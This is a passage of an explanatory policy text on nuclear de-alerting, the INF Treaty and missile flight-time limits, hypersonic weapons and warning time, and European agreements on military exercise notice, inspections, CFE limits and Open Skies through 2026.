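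Karas's comparisons show why a fair arrangement is hard to reach. A Russian SS-18 missile carried ten warheads, so Russia could restore more warheads per missile than the United States. But American bombers could go back on alert in days, long before Russia could rearm most of its silos. Taking the warheads off submarines in port would do little to weaken the United States, which relied on its submarines at sea, but Russia kept most of its submarines in port, where even conventional missiles could destroy them. Karas saw promise in removing warheads from missiles that both countries had already agreed to scrap, because neither would need to put them back.

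The Obama administration made the same argument in its Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010. Officials considered reducing the alert rates of silo missiles and the share of submarines at sea, and concluded that this could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". The government has not published its analysis, so outsiders cannot see which forces and delays it assumed.

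### Running the race

Kristensen and McKinzie tried to supply the missing analysis in a study partly funded by the governments of New Zealand and Switzerland. They imagined two countries, Red and Blue, each with ten silo-based missiles carrying ten warheads apiece. None of the missiles is on alert at the start. A crisis begins, both countries rush to ready their forces, and Blue finishes first.

Blue fires two missiles, which puts two warheads on each Red silo. Each pair has a 95% chance of destroying its target. Blue keeps eight missiles and 80 warheads, so it seems to have won. But the chance that all ten Red missiles are destroyed is only

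$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

There is therefore a 40% chance that at least one survives, with ten warheads that could strike ten of Blue's cities. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that no sensible leader would take that risk, even in a scenario designed to favour the first strike.

The result depends heavily on what happens after the first salvo. A surviving Red missile may still be off alert, perhaps waiting for a part or a warhead, and Blue has 80 warheads left. Bailey and Barish had warned that a second strike could destroy such survivors before they were ready. If Blue attacks all ten silos again with the same odds, each missile has only a 0.25% chance of surviving both attacks. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

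| Assumption | Chance that at least one Red missile survives |
|---|---|
| Each pair of warheads succeeds 80% of the time | 89% |
| 95%, as in the original example | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 95%, but all the pairs succeed or fail together | 5% |
| 95%, with a second salvo before Red is ready | 2.5% |

The example also leaves out the danger of waiting. A 40% risk of losing ten cities would deter anyone in calm times, but in a crisis Blue's leader would compare it with the chance that Red will strike first. If he thinks being disarmed is as bad as losing the cities, attacking looks better once he puts the chance of a Red attack above 40%. With a second salvo, the threshold falls to 2.5%. These figures are as artificial as the original ones, but they show that the critics' fear is logically sound for small forces that are entirely off alert.

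Real arsenals are larger, which supports Kristensen and McKinzie's case. Using the forces of 2012, they estimated that about 88 American and 37 Russian silo warheads would survive a surprise attack on missiles off alert. They then used a Pentagon computer model to simulate an attack on American cities with 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each, and found that it could cause 115 million casualties or more. They also calculated that the United States would need 516 warheads to attack Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia 943 to attack America's. Preparing that many would take time and be difficult to hide.

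But the 37 surviving missiles can be used to retaliate only if they have warheads and working crews. If Russia had moved the warheads to depots, the missiles in the 37 intact silos would be unarmed, and an attacker would aim at the depots. The calculation is more convincing for pins or soil than for the warhead storage that Kristensen and McKinzie propose.

Their plan starts more cautiously, with a first phase that would take two-thirds of the Minuteman missiles and all of Russia's SS-19s off alert, leaving about 660 American and 700 Russian warheads ready. Neither side would then gain much by re-alerting its other missiles first, because its rival's ready warheads could still respond. But those warheads could also be launched by mistake, so this phase would reduce the danger of a false alarm without removing it.

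Kristensen and McKinzie add that a race could happen today. In a crisis, the United States already plans to send more submarines to sea, load bombers and put reserve warheads on missiles, and Russia would probably interpret this as preparation for an attack. Kristensen and McKinzie would rather have a race that takes three months than one that takes three hours. But falling behind would be more dangerous if a country's missiles were all off alert, because it might have no warheads ready, whereas today it would still have hundreds.

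### What submarines change

David Wright, a physicist then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”* (2016) that the United States need not race to put its missiles back on alert in a crisis. Its submarines at sea would deter an attack whether or not its silo missiles were ready, so it could leave those missiles off alert whatever Russia did with its own. Re-alerting them would only bring back the danger of a mistaken launch when leaders were most likely to believe a false alarm.

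If Red in the Red and Blue example had one armed submarine that Blue could not find, destroying all ten silos would no longer protect Blue's cities, and a second salvo would not help. Like Britain's submarines, it would not have to be ready to fire within minutes.

This works better for the United States than for Russia. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie counted eight to ten American missile submarines at sea at any time, but estimated that Russia had only two on alert. Russia has built new submarines since, but they patrol closer to home, where American attack submarines may look for them. Russian leaders might therefore want their land missiles ready in a crisis even if American leaders did not. By Wright's logic, an American president should then leave American land missiles off alert even as Russia arms its own, but his advisers might disagree.

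The argument also depends on American submarines staying hidden. No navy is publicly known to be able to track them across the open ocean, but a breakthrough in detection, perhaps from better sensors and software that combined their data, would probably expose them all together. Losing all of them at once would then be more likely than if the chances of losing each one were independent. With an even and independent chance of sinking each of eight submarines at the same moment, a rival would sink all eight only once in 256 tries. Klare and Liang feared something similar to a detection breakthrough for missiles on trucks. A government that discovered during a crisis that its submarines could be found would want its silo missiles ready at once, which would restart the race.

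If the only aim is to threaten retaliation, enough warheads on submarines that an enemy can't find will do. But American war plans have also aimed to destroy an enemy's remaining weapons before it can use them, and a silo missile that needs a day to prepare is much less useful for that. Wright's critics may therefore accept everything he says about deterrence and still want the missiles on alert.

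### Two horizons

Supporters and opponents of de-alerting both say they want to give leaders more time. In *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (2010), Christopher Ford, then at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, attributes their disagreement to the different periods they have in mind. He observes that supporters worry about accidents and mistakes and think about the minutes between a warning and a launch, while opponents worry about deliberate attack and think about the days or weeks before any warning.

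If missiles take three days to prepare, a president cannot fire them in immediate response to an alarm. But if war looks possible by the weekend, he may have to decide whether to ready them on Wednesday, when he would otherwise have kept talking. The British government made this argument in 1998 when it refused to store its submarine warheads ashore, saying the step "could force a government into earlier and hastier decision making". Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, took the argument further in 2012, telling Congress that a president has the most time to consider when missiles are on alert, because he can launch them promptly whenever he decides.

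Payne's point is true only if the missile survives until the president has decided, and a silo missile under attack may not. The British argument is stronger, but a longer delay moves some of the pressure from the decision to fire a weapon to the earlier decision to ready it, which is much easier to reverse. That seems worthwhile unless readying the weapons itself provokes an attack.

Ford looks for a remedy that both camps could accept. He would keep the ability to launch on warning but make leaders less inclined to use it, by building command systems that could survive an attack and still send orders. A president who trusted those systems could wait until after the warheads landed. He also recommends missile defences, which would give leaders less reason to rush by offering some protection against an accidental launch or a small attack.

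Better command systems are the more convincing half of Ford's remedy. Karas reports that military establishments on both sides, when they had to choose, have usually preferred larger or more capable forces to better communications. But a state can improve its command system without a rival's permission, and this gives leaders more options after an attack without requiring them to act earlier in a crisis. Missile defences are harder to reconcile with the aim of giving leaders more time. Fetter warned that an American system able to stop Russian missiles would push Russia to add warheads or make its missiles readier to launch, and that China might react similarly. Ford's remedy could then give one president more time to decide while leaving another with less.

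### Why two candidates changed course

In May 2000 George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, said the United States should take "as many weapons as possible" off "high-alert, hair-trigger status". In October 2007 Barack Obama promised to work with Russia to do the same for ballistic missiles. As president, each kept nearly all the silo missiles on alert.

According to Brown and Lewis, Bush's posture review dealt with the promise by concluding that American forces were not on hair-trigger alert in the first place, because they had safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. Strategic Command says the same, and prefers the term "day-to-day alert". "Hair-trigger" expresses a judgement about risk, so officials could reject the term without changing how quickly missiles could be launched. The Bush administration did move many warheads from missiles to a reserve, and putting them back would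 take weeks, months or even years, but a Pentagon official said this was not de-alerting.

Obama's promise was on the White House website in early 2009. Kristensen and McKinzie found that it disappeared within months, once work on the 2010 review began, and that he left it out of his speech on nuclear disarmament in Prague that April. The promise had also depended on Russia's cooperation. Kristensen and McKinzie knew of no sign that Moscow wanted to lower its alert levels, and Russian officials seemed to worry more about American missile defences.

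A presidential candidate can promise safer missiles without saying which capabilities they should lose, but a president who wants to make them slower to launch also has to change the war plans. Bush and Obama both kept the requirement to threaten an enemy's forces. The Pentagon also ran the reviews and had a decade of studies, many of them secret, that advised against de-alerting. A former official told Kristensen and McKinzie that a 2009 paper by two analysts at a defence contractor had helped shape the Joint Chiefs' position. The analysts argued that de-alerting was possible but did not yet make sense, and recommended retiring missiles gradually instead.

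Domestic politics probably mattered as well. Obama needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve New START in 2010, and a fight over alert levels could have lost him votes. If a president takes missiles off alert and a crisis follows, opponents can blame him immediately, but he will get no credit for preventing a mistaken launch.

Some of the officers who defended the policy in uniform later changed their minds, including Cartwright and Eugene Habiger, who ran Strategic Command from 1996 to 1998. In remarks that Wright quotes, Habiger said in 2016 that the armed services would do nothing until "the Big Kahuna", meaning the president, told them to, but would then have the missiles and submarines off alert within hours. Outside support had not persuaded either president, but it continued after Obama left office. Wright (2017), in *We’ve Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too*, welcomed a *Scientific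 American* editorial that called for taking American missiles off alert, twenty years after the magazine published the original proposal.

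## Limits on missile flight time

Taking missiles off alert delays their launch. Rivals can also lengthen missiles' flight time by keeping their fastest missiles far from each other's capitals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do this with land-based missiles in a 1987 treaty that lasted until 2019. They also discussed two limits on submarine-launched missiles but never agreed on either.

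### The Pershing II

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe unless talks with Moscow succeeded by the end of 1983. According to *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov*, 464 of these were cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft and would have taken at least two hours to reach Moscow. The other 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles.

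The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982) gives three reasons for Soviet anxiety about the missile. With its official range of 1,800 kilometres, it could reach the western Soviet Union from West Germany, and the Soviets knew that the contractor had originally claimed 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow. Radars on the Soviet border would first detect it eight to ten minutes before impact, which the CIA considered useless as warning of a nuclear attack. Its warhead could steer towards its target accurately enough to destroy buried command posts.

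The CIA thought Moscow complained in public about range and flight time partly to hide its worry about the bunkers. But the two worries are connected, because a missile that can destroy the bunker within ten minutes leaves a leader no time to decide and no safe place to wait. Perimeter had grown out of the same fear of a strike on the leadership.

Documents posted by the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders exaggerated the danger of war to try to stop the deployment. But the archive's later study of Soviet sources (National Security Archive, 2018) concludes that the arrival of both sides' missiles in Europe made war through miscalculation more likely.

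The Soviet Union responded by threatening to put the United States in the same position. On 24 November 1983, as the first Pershing IIs arrived, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced that his country was leaving the talks and would deploy comparable weapons at sea. Viktor Issraelyan (1983) passed the statement to the United Nations' disarmament negotiators in *Letter dated 8 December 1983*. In May 1984 the Soviet defence minister said that additional submarines off the American coast could strike within ten minutes, the same time he gave for the Pershing II (The Christian Science Monitor, *Soviet nuclear subs placed off US coast, USSR says*). American officials were unimpressed. Time reported that five older Soviet missile submarines already patrolled near American shores, and that the two new ones would be easier to watch there.

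### The 1987 treaty

President Reagan had offered in November 1981 to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles aimed at Western Europe, a proposal known as the zero option (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Moscow refused to trade missiles it already had for missiles the Americans had not yet deployed. By 1987 the American missiles were in place and Gorbachev was in power. In February he agreed to a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles. By July the Soviet side had accepted on-site inspection in principle (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). West Germany's own Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads, remained an obstacle. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, agreement became possible only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to destroy them.

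Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It gave both countries three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), and it banned new ones. By Atomic Archive's count, the United States destroyed 846 missiles, including all 234 Pershing IIs, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019).

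Inspectors first checked each side's declared numbers on site, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the bases had closed. For thirteen years either side could also demand short-notice visits to declared sites, up to twenty a year at first and ten a year by the end. After inspectors named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

Inspectors also permanently monitored one current or former missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, according to *INF Treaty*. Votkinsk mattered more because it still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. American inspectors could X-ray containers leaving the plant to tell the two apart.

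Gaining decision time was one of several Soviet motives and hardly an American one. The United States mainly wanted to eliminate the SS-20s and keep its alliance together. The *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987) states its aim as "strengthening strategic stability" and defines the banned missiles by range, not flight time. Negotiators concerned mainly with flight time could have exempted slow cruise missiles and would have wanted to discuss submarines. The extra minutes for Soviet leaders were therefore largely a by-product, though they had reason to want them.

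### A ban on low, fast test flights

Submarine missiles offered a more direct way to limit flight time. A missile fired at less than its full range can take a flattened path because it has energy to spare, while the normal arc uses the least. Gronlund and Wright modelled the American Trident II and obtained these times:

| Distance | Path | Highest point | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,400 km | Normal | 1,340 km | 29.2 minutes |
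| 1,850 km | Normal | 450 km | 12.5 minutes |
| 1,850 km | Low | 120 km | 7.2 minutes |
| 3,000 km | Low | 155 km | 10.1 minutes |

The earlier submarine example allowed four minutes for detection and assessment and five for launching the retaliatory missiles. From 1,850 kilometres, the normal path leaves the president

$$12.5 - 4 - 5 = 3.5$$

minutes, and the low path leaves

$$7.2 - 4 - 5 = -1.8$$

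Even a president who decided instantly would be almost two minutes too late to launch the silo missiles.

An attacker would get the full benefit of a low path only for the first missiles. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) estimated that a Soviet submarine with twelve missiles needed four to five minutes to fire them all, nearly as much time as the low path saves. Several submarines could each fire a few, but bringing them all close to the coast at once would risk revealing the attack.

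Gronlund and Wright proposed banning any test in which a submarine-launched missile peaked at less than three-quarters of the normal height for the distance it flew. At 1,850 kilometres, the limit would be about 340 kilometres, so a missile that peaked at 120 kilometres would clearly violate the ban. Permitted flights would take at least 85% of the normal time, or 10.6 minutes at this distance. Each side already tracked the other's missile tests. The CIA had seen no Soviet tests with such low paths, and had "high confidence" that it would detect them and understand their purpose.

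A cheater could pretend that a test on a low trajectory was a failed normal test. Gronlund and Wright thought a series of such failures would be suspicious, especially if nobody destroyed the missiles when they strayed off course. They also argued that a surprise attack needs a very reliable weapon, which would require many tests.

They conceded that a country could finish those tests fairly quickly once it had openly left the agreement. The time needed would depend on the missile. Gronlund and Wright thought existing missiles would need at most a little more heat shielding, but the CIA had concluded ten years earlier that Soviet submarine missiles would need new or modified guidance, fire-control systems and warhead casings. If both were right about the missiles they studied most closely, the United States could have broken out of a ban sooner than the Soviet Union.

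Both governments proposed the ban, at different times. The United States raised it in the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, but dropped it when Soviet negotiators tied it to zones for missile submarines. Gorbachev proposed it to Reagan in December 1987. Congress then passed a bill that included a ban on American tests for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, but Reagan vetoed the bill. Talks under President George H. W. Bush stalled too. Gronlund and Wright report that Moscow again wanted to discuss other protections against surprise attack, and seemed reluctant to give up low trajectories while the United States was pursuing missile defences. A missile that stays below about 100 kilometres can pass under space-based interceptors.

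### Keeping submarines away from the coast

A stand-off zone could add much more flight time than a test ban. Moving a submarine's launch point from 1,850 to 7,400 kilometres away would lengthen a missile's normal flight from 12.5 to 29.2 minutes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gorbachev's Sly Naval Proposals*, Gorbachev wanted ships with nuclear weapons to stay out of range of each other's coasts. Taken literally, his proposal would have made missile submarines useless as a deterrent, so a workable zone would have to keep them far enough away to prevent short flights but still within range.

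Satellites and radars can observe missile flight tests, but submarine keep-out zones are harder to verify. A navy can prove that it is respecting a zone only by revealing something about where its submarines are, and a violation may go unnoticed until the missiles are launched. In the 1980s, American listening networks might have detected a Soviet submarine inside a zone, but the Soviet navy had little chance of finding an American one.

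The physicist Clifford Singer (2017) favours patrol zones for a different reason: they would help a country under attack work out whose submarine had fired. He has suggested ways to check that submarines stay in their zones. A sealed navigation unit aboard each submarine would occasionally, perhaps once a day, release enough data to show that it had stayed in its zone without revealing exactly where it was. Underwater microphones would monitor the boundaries, and inspectors would check the sealed units in port.

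Such a system might work in peacetime, but a submarine travelling at 20 knots covers about 890 kilometres in a day, so it could be deep inside a forbidden zone before its next report was due. A navy might also stop reporting in a crisis, as it might under Garwin's scheme for locating submarines, and the other side would not know whether the submarines were approaching.

The US Navy objected to almost any rule about where its ships could go. Its best-recorded arguments are against related proposals, such as areas closed to anti-submarine forces and Gorbachev's 1987 plan to limit military activity in the northern seas. The Naval Submarine League's *Zones of Peace* defends freedom of the seas and quotes Admiral Carlisle Trost, then head of the navy, warning that Gorbachev's plan would reduce stability and make it harder to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. Linton Brooks, a former submarine commander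 and arms negotiator, argued that limits on forward submarine operations were unnecessary because no prudent planner could count on destroying all or most of a rival's missile submarines.

Brooks addresses the fear that a country might lose its submarines, but not the fear of a ten-minute attack on its capital, which is the reason for a stand-off zone. Longer-range missiles partly reduced that danger without an agreement because, as the CIA noted in 1982, they allowed Soviet submarines to patrol near home and still be within range of the United States. But a state that moves its submarines back for its own safety can send them forward again at any time.

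### How the treaty ended

The INF Treaty was much easier to check than a zone at sea. It banned all missiles of certain types, so nobody had to count them, and after 1991 a single SS-20 anywhere would have proved a violation. The missiles were large, a new ballistic missile needed test flights that others could track, and inspectors could watch the factory gate. The two governments' treaty commission met 26 times in its first thirteen years, according to the State Department, and its early meetings worked out the details of inspection.

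The right to inspect expired in May 2001. After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence, which worked less well for cruise missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American officials eventually said they thought Russia had hidden it by testing it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over shorter distances from a truck. Neither kind of test was illegal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a truck-mounted missile with a banned range.

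Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the launcher and the missile's container to foreign officers, but this could not settle the dispute, because nobody can tell from the outside how far a cruise missile will fly. The United States had noticed the cheating and publicly accused Russia before the missile entered service, but the treaty provided no way to make Russia stop.

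China gave Washington another reason to leave the treaty. It had never joined and had built a large force of intermediate-range missiles, while the treaty barred American forces in the Pacific from deploying any on land. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

The part of the INF Treaty that affected decision time, its ban on fast intermediate-range missiles, survived the first five years of the confrontation over Ukraine. Neither side brought these missiles back after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russia's 9M729 was not one of them, since it would need over two hours to fly 2,000 kilometres. But Russia had already prepared a way around the ban. In 2012 it tested the RS-26 missile at about 5,800 kilometres, far enough to count as an intercontinental missile under New START, and then tested it at about 2,000.

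### After 2019

Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the old limit. Putin offered a moratorium, promising not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had none. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections covering that missile in Kaliningrad and American missile-defence sites in Europe, but the proposal led to no agreement.

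In April 2024 the US Army took its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced plans to station Tomahawks in Germany from 2026, and hypersonic missiles later. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said the missile's design came from the RS-26. Russia declared its moratorium over in August 2025, moved Oreshniks to Belarus that December and fired another at western Ukraine in January 2026.

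These missiles leave very different amounts of time to decide how to respond. A Tomahawk fired from Germany would take about two hours to reach Moscow, although it flies low and Russia might detect it late. A ballistic missile fired from Belarus at Berlin, about 1,000 kilometres away, would arrive in eight or nine minutes. Moscow says the Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, and European governments could not be sure before impact whether one did. Europe is therefore in roughly the position the Soviet Union complained about in 1983.

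### Do hypersonic weapons shorten warning?

Russian officials call the Oreshnik hypersonic, meaning that it flies at more than five times the speed of sound, as does every ballistic missile with a comparable range. Specialists usually reserve the word for weapons that also manoeuvre in the atmosphere, but the Pershing II, which had a steerable warhead, arguably met even that definition. The newer types of hypersonic weapon are gliders, which skim the upper atmosphere after a rocket accelerates them, and cruise missiles with engines that work at very high speed.

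Gliders save little or no flight time compared with ballistic missiles. In 2020 David Wright and Cameron Tracy calculated that a glider crossing an intercontinental distance would take longer than a comparable ballistic missile on a low path, because air resistance slows the glider. Over 2,000 kilometres, a glider averaging 3 kilometres a second would arrive in about eleven minutes, compared with about thirteen for a ballistic missile on a normal arc. The saving is large only when the alternative is a subsonic cruise missile.

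Warning from radar shrinks much more, because the glider stays low and the curve of the Earth hides it. A radar at ground level can see an object at height *h* from a distance of roughly

$$d = \sqrt{2Rh}$$

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. A glider at 40 kilometres comes into view about 710 kilometres away. At 5 kilometres a second, it arrives less than two and a half minutes later. An intercontinental warhead on a normal arc is over 1,000 kilometres up for much of its flight, so a radar near the target would see it roughly eleven minutes before impact. Radars closer to the attacker would see both sooner.

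Satellites can still detect the glider's rocket at launch, so a leader facing an intercontinental attack would learn of it about half an hour ahead, as before. But he would lose some eight or nine minutes of radar confirmation, the check that Petrov was waiting for in 1983. If launching takes seven minutes, confirmation that comes two minutes before impact is too late, and he would have to trust the satellites or ride out the attack. Wright and Tracy note that satellites could also track the glider's heat for most of its flight, which would give him a second check, though from the same kind of sensor.

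A revived INF Treaty would ban the Oreshnik but might not cover gliders. The 1987 text covered ballistic missiles, which coast along an arc for most of their flight, and cruise missiles, which propel themselves and stay up by aerodynamic lift. A glider also stays up by lift, but without a running engine. Negotiators could cover gliders by banning any ground-launched weapon with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever path it takes. That ban would still not cover missiles fired from aircraft and ships, including the Kinzhal and Zircon, which Russia has used against Ukraine.

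## Notice and readiness rules for armies in Europe

A missile can cross Europe in minutes, but an army needs days or weeks to assemble its tanks. Between 1986 and 1992, European governments agreed to give notice of exercises, limit equipment, and allow flights over each other's territory. These rules were meant to make armies even slower and their movements easier to see. No attempt to slow conventional war by agreement has been more thorough. Russia has since left or stopped applying each of these agreements.

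### The fear of surprise attack

For years American intelligence expected any Warsaw Pact offensive in Europe to follow weeks of preparation by 85 to 90 divisions. The CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977) explains why analysts dropped that assumption. A large build-up would warn NATO, which might reinforce its troops or strike first, so Soviet planners had a reason to attack with the forces they already kept in Central Europe.

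Exercises could hide preparations for war. Warsaw Pact troops held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968, shortly before invading it, and Egypt disguised its preparations for the October 1973 war as an annual exercise. According to the CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), analysts might not always be able to tell preparations for an exercise from preparations for war. They were confident of seeing what Warsaw Pact forces could do, but thought they might not agree until late on what Soviet leaders intended. Political leaders might also fail to act on an ambiguous warning because they doubted it or feared that reacting would start a war.

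Decision time in a land war comes from a subtraction like the one for missiles:

$$\text{decision time} = \text{visible preparation} - \text{detection and assessment} - \text{mobilisation}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs thirty days to prepare, while the defender needs a week to understand what is happening and two weeks to mobilise. The defender's leaders then have nine days to decide. If the attacker needs only ten days, they are eleven days short, and their generals will want to mobilise at the first sign of any large exercise. The defender would have more time if the attacker's preparations took longer or were easier to interpret.

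### Notice, observers and inspectors

The first rules, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops and made inviting observers optional. The 35 states in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), including the United States and the Soviet Union, went much further in the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). The CSCE, which later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), replaced that document with the Vienna Document in 1990 and has revised the new one four times, most recently in 2011. The archive CVCE (2005) reproduces the 1999 version, whose main thresholds still apply.

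| Rule | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an exercise | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Size that requires observers | Set by troop numbers | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Largest exercises | Above 75,000 troops, only if announced over a year ahead | Above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks, only once in three calendar years |

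Under the Vienna rules, a state must announce an exercise with more than 40,000 troops by 15 November two calendar years ahead. An exercise on 1 January 2012 would have had to be announced by 15 November 2010, more than thirteen months earlier. A state may also hold no more than six exercises a year with between 13,000 and 40,000 troops, and no more than three of these may involve over 25,000. Besides informing neighbours, these limits reduce how often a large force is legitimately in the field, fuelled and under a single command.

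Governments can also send inspectors, which the Soviet Union had resisted for decades. A host has to answer a request within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. Four inspectors then have 48 hours to inspect an area that can be large enough for an army-level exercise. A government could therefore have its own officers' findings about four days after asking. The Vienna Document adds a yearly exchange of data on forces and a procedure for questioning troop movements that worry a neighbour. The neighbour can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, then a meeting with that state, and finally a meeting of all the members.

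These rules are all politically binding, meaning governments promised to comply but did not ratify a treaty. They mostly cover land forces, and apply to navies and air forces only when they support or land troops. Separate agreements deal with encounters at sea.

The Stockholm negotiators also left an exception that Russia later used heavily. If the troops themselves receive no advance warning of an exercise, their government need only announce it when it starts, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. Armies want such drills because they test readiness better than exercises whose date the unit has known for six weeks.

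### Ceilings and overflights

Notice alone would not have reassured NATO while Soviet tank armies were stationed in East Germany. On 19 November 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, which set equal limits on each side's weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the limits for each side as 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Lower limits in particular zones kept either side from massing all its permitted weapons at the front.

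The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (2023) credits the treaty with removing an overwhelming Soviet advantage in conventional weapons. Its members destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023). Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. NATO governments complained, but this evasion still gave them more warning, because tanks in Siberia would have to travel a long way by rail before they could threaten Germany.

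The Open Skies Treaty, signed on 24 March 1992 and in force from 2002, let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory, with cameras good enough to tell a tank from a truck. The host country got 72 hours' notice before the aircraft arrived, and any member could buy the pictures. Smaller countries gained more from this than the United States, which already had better pictures from its satellites. Without the treaty, they would have had to rely on allies to tell them what was across a border.

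Together, the three agreements were supposed to work like this:

1. The ceilings leave too few weapons near the front for a large offensive.
2. An attacker has to bring more by road and rail, which takes weeks.
3. Other governments see the movement from satellites, aircraft or the ground.
4. They compare it with the exercises announced for that period. If it is missing or larger than announced, they ask for an explanation and send inspectors.
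5. If the answers are poor, they start to mobilise before the attacker is ready.

The first two steps lengthen the attacker's preparations, and the next two shorten the time a defender needs to interpret them. An aggressor can refuse to answer in step 4, but the defender learns something from the refusal.

### Staying under the thresholds

The rules were designed for a war between two alliances, but the wars that followed were smaller. The OSCE noted in 2010 that the dangerous deployments before the Russian-Georgian war of August 2008 had not been big enough to require observers. Each state has to accept only three inspections a year, and the OSCE also found that governments tended to use these up early in the year. A government planning military activity for the autumn could therefore expect few inspections.

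A state could also avoid giving notice by dividing a large exercise on paper, because the requirement applies to troops under a single operational command. It could have 40,000 soldiers in the field without notice by running five exercises of 8,000 each under five commands. Rosa-Hernández (2023), in *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*, describes NATO's complaint that Russia regularly did something similar, splitting its biggest manoeuvres into smaller ones and calling some of them snap exercises. In 2017 Russia and Belarus reported 12,700 troops in their joint exercise Zapad, 300 below the level that requires observers, while Western estimates were several times higher.

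Snap exercises caused the most trouble. On 26 February 2014 Russia announced one with 38,000 soldiers. It did not have to give 42 days' notice because it said the troops had received no warning. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament of Crimea. Moscow has defended its snap exercises as genuine tests of readiness, and many may have been. The notice rule was meant to remove this kind of doubt, but the exception made it impossible to tell which exercises were genuine.

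Both sides saw a need to revise the rules, but at different times. Russia proposed changes several times before 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), but the United States and its allies were not interested, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the NATO countries wanted changes and Russia refused. In 2019 Germany and 33 other states submitted a package of revisions, which Russia rejected.

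### Before the invasion of Ukraine

In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine, and Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask why. Russia replied that it had no obligation to explain, but let Swiss inspectors visit the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod. Many of the troops then returned to their bases. The build-up resumed in the autumn, and several states used the procedure again in December.

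In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. Latvia asked to inspect Russian forces to find out whether Russia should have given notice of their activities. Russia refused because of Covid-19, and soon stopped accepting any inspections. Russian officials said the exercise in Belarus was too small to require notice, but NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there, more than three times the threshold.

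Ukraine demanded another explanation on 11 February, and Russia again gave none. At a meeting under the Vienna Document a week later, the American ambassador estimated the Russian force in and near Ukraine at 169,000 to 190,000 personnel. The Allied Resolve exercise was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the troops would stay. Four days later some of them drove south towards Kyiv. The exercise had served as cover for an invasion, a tactic Western analysts had feared since the 1970s.

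### What remains in 2026

| Agreement | Russia's exit | Other exits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Suspended in December 2007, left the consultative group in 2015, withdrew on 7 November 2023 | NATO members suspended it in response | No limits or inspections apply between NATO and Russia |
| Open Skies Treaty | Withdrew on 18 December 2021 | The United States withdrew on 22 November 2020 | In force among the remaining members |
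| Vienna Document | Suspended in January 2022, stopped applying it for good that March | Czechia suspended it towards Russia in July 2022 | Formally in force for all 57 states, but Russia does not apply it |

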